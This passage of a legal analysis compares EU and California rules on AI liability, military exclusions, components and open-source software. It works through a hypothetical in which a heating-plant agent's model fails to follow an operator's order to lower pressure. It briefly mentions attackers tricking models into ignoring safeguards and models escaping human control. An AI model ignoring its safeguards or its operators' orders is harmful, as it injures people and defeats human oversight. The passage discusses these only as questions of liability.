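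The Code also allows comparisons between models. According to an encyclopaedia entry, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a signatory can skip independent external evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been shown to comply. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, says in its *Overview of the Code of Practice* that signatories can also skip publishing summaries for such models. The Code's test is stricter than the argument available under the FRONTIER Act, where a developer might compare its model with any free model on the internet, including a dangerous one that nobody has assessed.

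### When an answer is a product

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless. It defines software as a product, and its recitals (*Directive on liability for defective products*, 2024) add that software is still a product when customers use it over the internet as a service. OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a "software based service" would not take the chatbot outside the Directive.

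Information, however, is not a product. Recital 13 excludes the content of digital files, such as e-books, and "the mere source code of software". The EU's highest court reached a similar result for print in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, much as the Ninth Circuit had held for the mushroom guide.

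A chatbot's answer falls between the two categories. A developer would compare it to the newspaper column. A claimant would reply that the newspaper printed finished text, while a chatbot generates its answer by running, and that the European Union's recitals accept that software can cause damage "through its execution". The claimant could also cite Recital 32, under which a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm caused by that behaviour. The claimant's argument seems better when a chatbot invents a fatal dose, because the software has malfunctioned.

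It is weaker for an accurate weapon recipe, because the families of the dead would first have to show that the model was defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. Recital 46 describes foreseeable use as the result of "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and an attack is not lawful. The families could point to Recital 55, under which a manufacturer's liability is not reduced when a hacker exploits a weakness in its product. If the attacker had tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards, they could argue that this was a similar weakness. Whether the recipe was in a library would affect the argument about causation, but no rule would make it decisive.

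The Directive makes one exception for files that control machines, treating a digital file for a 3D printer or machine tool as a product. US export rules similarly treat some gun files differently from written descriptions. But the Directive provides compensation for defective files, and a file that prints a working gun is not defective in the ordinary sense.

### Military and national-security use

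Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity", as quoted in *Article 2*, a copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The exclusion covers contractors as well as soldiers and does not require the use to be lawful. The main reason for it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 24*, is that the EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states. California leaves out federal activity for a similar constitutional reason, though the EU's exclusion more closely follows the limits of the EU's powers.

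SB 53's exemption for "lawful activity of the federal government" is wider than Article 2(3) in one respect, because it covers peaceful work. If a federal agency uses a model to run a dam, SB 53 exempts the resulting danger. Article 2(3) would not cover a European water authority that did the same, because supplying water is not a military or security purpose.

SB 53 also excludes a risk from the developer's duties, while Article 2(3) excludes an "AI system", which the Act distinguishes from the general-purpose model inside it. A developer that sells a model to the public therefore keeps its duty under the Act to assess that model's systemic risks, even if an army is one of its customers. The developer could still argue that military operations are outside the Commission's authority and leave them out of the assessment.

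The Act does not cover an army's military use of a civilian system, according to Recital 24 as reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm. The exclusion applies only "in so far" as the use is military, so the Act still covers civilian uses of the same system. If the army later lends the system to the police for ordinary crime, the Act applies again. A company that sells the same drone software to an army and a mountain rescue service must follow the Act for that software, but the Act does not restrict the army's military use of it.

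The boundary between policing and national security is less clear. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about phone and internet records, the EU's highest court held that a government cannot avoid EU law merely by saying that a measure protects national security. The Act's exclusion is more explicit than the rules in that case, but a court could still ask whether national security was the real purpose.

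In 2024 the United States signed the AI treaty of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. The treaty binds governments rather than developers (Council of Europe, 2024). It covers public authorities and "private actors acting on their behalf". The same wording in SB 53 would have settled the question it leaves open about federal contractors.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI doesn't cover national defence. A government may also choose not to apply it to national security activities, on the understanding that they respect international law, including human rights law, and the country's own democratic institutions. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), an article on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, calls this a "blanket exemption". That overstates the exemption, because the condition still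 applies, although the treaty doesn't say who decides whether a secret programme has met it. The condition resembles the word "lawful" in SB 53 but refers to international law, which a government can't change by passing a statute.

| Use of a model | Does SB 53's federal-activity exemption apply? | Does the AI Act apply to the system? | Does the Council of Europe treaty apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
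| An air force selects targets | Yes, if it is the US Air Force and acts lawfully | No | No |
| An intelligence agency searches phone records | Yes, if the agency is federal and acts lawfully | No | Only if the government chooses to apply it |
| A civilian agency controls a city's water supply | Yes, if the agency is federal and acts lawfully | Yes | Yes, if it could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
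| City police identify suspects | No | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, similarly excludes AI used solely for national defence or national security, as specified by presidential decree.

The Product Liability Directive has no exclusion for military products. If an army's AI drone crashes into a street, people it injures could claim against the manufacturer. The manufacturer has a defence if the defect resulted from complying with "legal requirements", but a purchase contract is not obviously one. The defence is therefore probably narrower than the American one in *Boyle*, which protects a supplier that followed the government's specifications.

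### Components and joint liability

SB 53 has an exemption for harm done in combination with other software, whereas the AI Act treats combination as something to assess. The European Commission's recital says that systemic risk depends partly on a model's "access to tools", and it mentions models that control physical systems or interfere with critical infrastructure. A developer that tested its model without tools would miss much of this risk. A developer that sells its model only as part of its own finished product still has duties for the model, in addition to those for the system, according to a recital in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act.

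For compensation, the Directive starts from a rule much like the American component parts doctrine. The maker of a finished product is liable if the product is defective, even when the defect comes from a component it chose to build in. The component's maker is also liable if the component was defective and made the whole product defective. A model that a company rents over the internet can be a component, because the definition includes digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions.

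A manufacturer is not responsible for every program a customer might connect to its product. Under the European Union's recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it possible or by recommending certain brands. If a user adds a faulty plug-in to an agent, the agent's maker is not liable for the plug-in, though the plug-in's maker might be. But courts deciding whether the agent itself is defective must consider the foreseeable effect of other products on it, so an agent that obeys any plug-in without checking could be defective.

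Under the European Union's text, if two companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from either. The company that pays can then try to recover a share from the other. A company also cannot reduce its liability because a third party's act helped cause the damage. A developer whose defective model helped a criminal could not deduct the criminal's share of the blame, though it might be able to in California.

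A component maker still has several defences. It is not liable if it proves that the fault lay in the finished product's design or in the instructions that the product's maker gave it. It can also avoid liability if nobody, not just the company itself, could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product. This defence could matter for models whose behaviour surprises the whole field, though member states may keep older laws that remove it.

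A manufacturer can also avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, unless the defect comes from software or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change the model at any time, so it can rarely use this defence.

Claimants have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order a company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if it refuses. If a case is too complex to prove in the normal way, the court must presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. Recital 48 gives the example of a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. This presumption would not help every claimant. In the earlier example where hacking tools had improved, the model accounted for only 17 per cent of successful attacks,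 so without other evidence a claimant could not show that the model was likely to have caused a particular attack.

Under the Directive, contracts and national laws cannot limit what a manufacturer owes to the injured person. Recital 56 specifically rules out financial ceilings. A member state therefore could not apply Illinois's proposed liability shield to claims under the Directive, or cap an AI developer's liability for them as American law does for nuclear operators.

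### Open-source software

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Posting such software in a public repository does not by itself make it commercial. A company that builds the software into something it sells is liable for the software's defects, but the volunteers who wrote it are not. The exclusion therefore moves responsibility to the business that chose the software, whereas SB 53's combined-software exemption depends on what the model contributed to the harm.

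Open-weight models may not qualify for the exclusion. It is debatable whether they are "free and open-source", because their developers often publish the weights but not the training data or code, and some licences restrict use. A company that gives a model away to attract customers for its paid services may also be acting commercially, because the Directive covers commercial products supplied free of charge. A university that published a model purely for research would have a better claim to the exclusion.

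The AI Act has its own open-source exclusion. In DATUREX's copy of the Act, the exclusion applies only to AI systems, and not to all of them: high-risk systems are among those left out. A free and open-source model that poses systemic risk is still subject to the rules on assessing that risk.

### When the Directive applies, and what it leaves out

The Directive applies to products that reach the market on or after 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", while the old law covered only products sold before that date, so neither would have covered a product first sold on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap in May by changing the words to "after 8 December".

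Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software. A model released in autumn 2026 therefore stays under the old rules unless a later update changes it so substantially that it counts as a new product.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. If a state is late, a victim there generally can't rely on the Directive against a private company, because directives bind states. The state's courts would have to interpret its existing law in line with the Directive as far as possible, and the victim might be able to sue the state for the delay.

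The Directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, property damage and the loss of some data. It does not cover purely financial losses or damage to property used exclusively for work. NotPetya mostly hurt companies, so a similar AI attack could cause billions in damage but lead to few claims under the Directive. SB 53, however, would count property damage above $1 billion as catastrophic regardless of who owned the property.

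Companies with such losses have to rely on national fault law, which differs from one member state to another. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made those claims easier by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

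### An agent that runs a heating plant

Suppose a company sells an agent that controls district heating plants, which pipe hot water to homes. It built the agent from an American developer's frontier model and open-source tools that volunteers maintain. An operator orders the agent to lower the pressure, but the model does not carry out the order, and one of the tools fails to pass on an alarm. A pipe bursts, scalding 12 people and flooding their homes and a shop.

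In the EU, the model's developer had to assess whether the model could escape human control or interfere with infrastructure, but it did not have to study this plant. The company that built the agent knew the plant better. Its agent is probably a high-risk system, because a failure in a heating network endangers people, so the Act will require the company to manage the risk and provide for human oversight. But the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of an amending law that took effect in July, shows that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, until December 2027 for systems like this one. The volunteers do not have to assess anything.

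In California, the agent's builder has no duties under SB 53, because it only uses someone else's model. The developer must plan for a loss of control that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, so it doesn't have to plan for one that scalds 12. The combined-software exemption makes no difference, because the accident is below that threshold and the model contributed to it anyway. The developer must still report a loss of control that injured someone. It would also have to report in the EU, where Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115* describes a duty to tell the Commission about serious incidents "without undue delay".

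Suppose the residents' medical costs and lost earnings come to 6 million (in euros or dollars), their damaged belongings to 1 million, and their pain and suffering to 6 million. The agent's builder is bankrupt. Under the Directive, if a court finds that the model was defective and made the agent defective, the residents can claim all 13 million from the developer, provided national law compensates pain and suffering. They might also sue the developer's importer or representative in the EU, so that they would not have to pursue an American company.

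If a California jury in a negligence case put 30 per cent of the fault on the developer, the developer might have to pay the full 7 million for financial losses but only 1.8 million for pain and suffering. The residents would collect 8.8 million of their 13 million. They could also bring a product liability claim, but they would first have to persuade the court that the model is a product.

The developer would owe nothing under the Directive if the model had worked properly and the builder had wired the operator's controls to the wrong function. The residents would then have a good claim against a company with no money. The Directive lets member states set up compensation funds for victims in that position but does not require them to.

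The shopkeeper is worse off in Europe on this point. The Directive does not cover stock kept only for business, so she would have to prove under national law that someone was at fault. In California she could sue in negligence for the damaged stock, alongside the residents.
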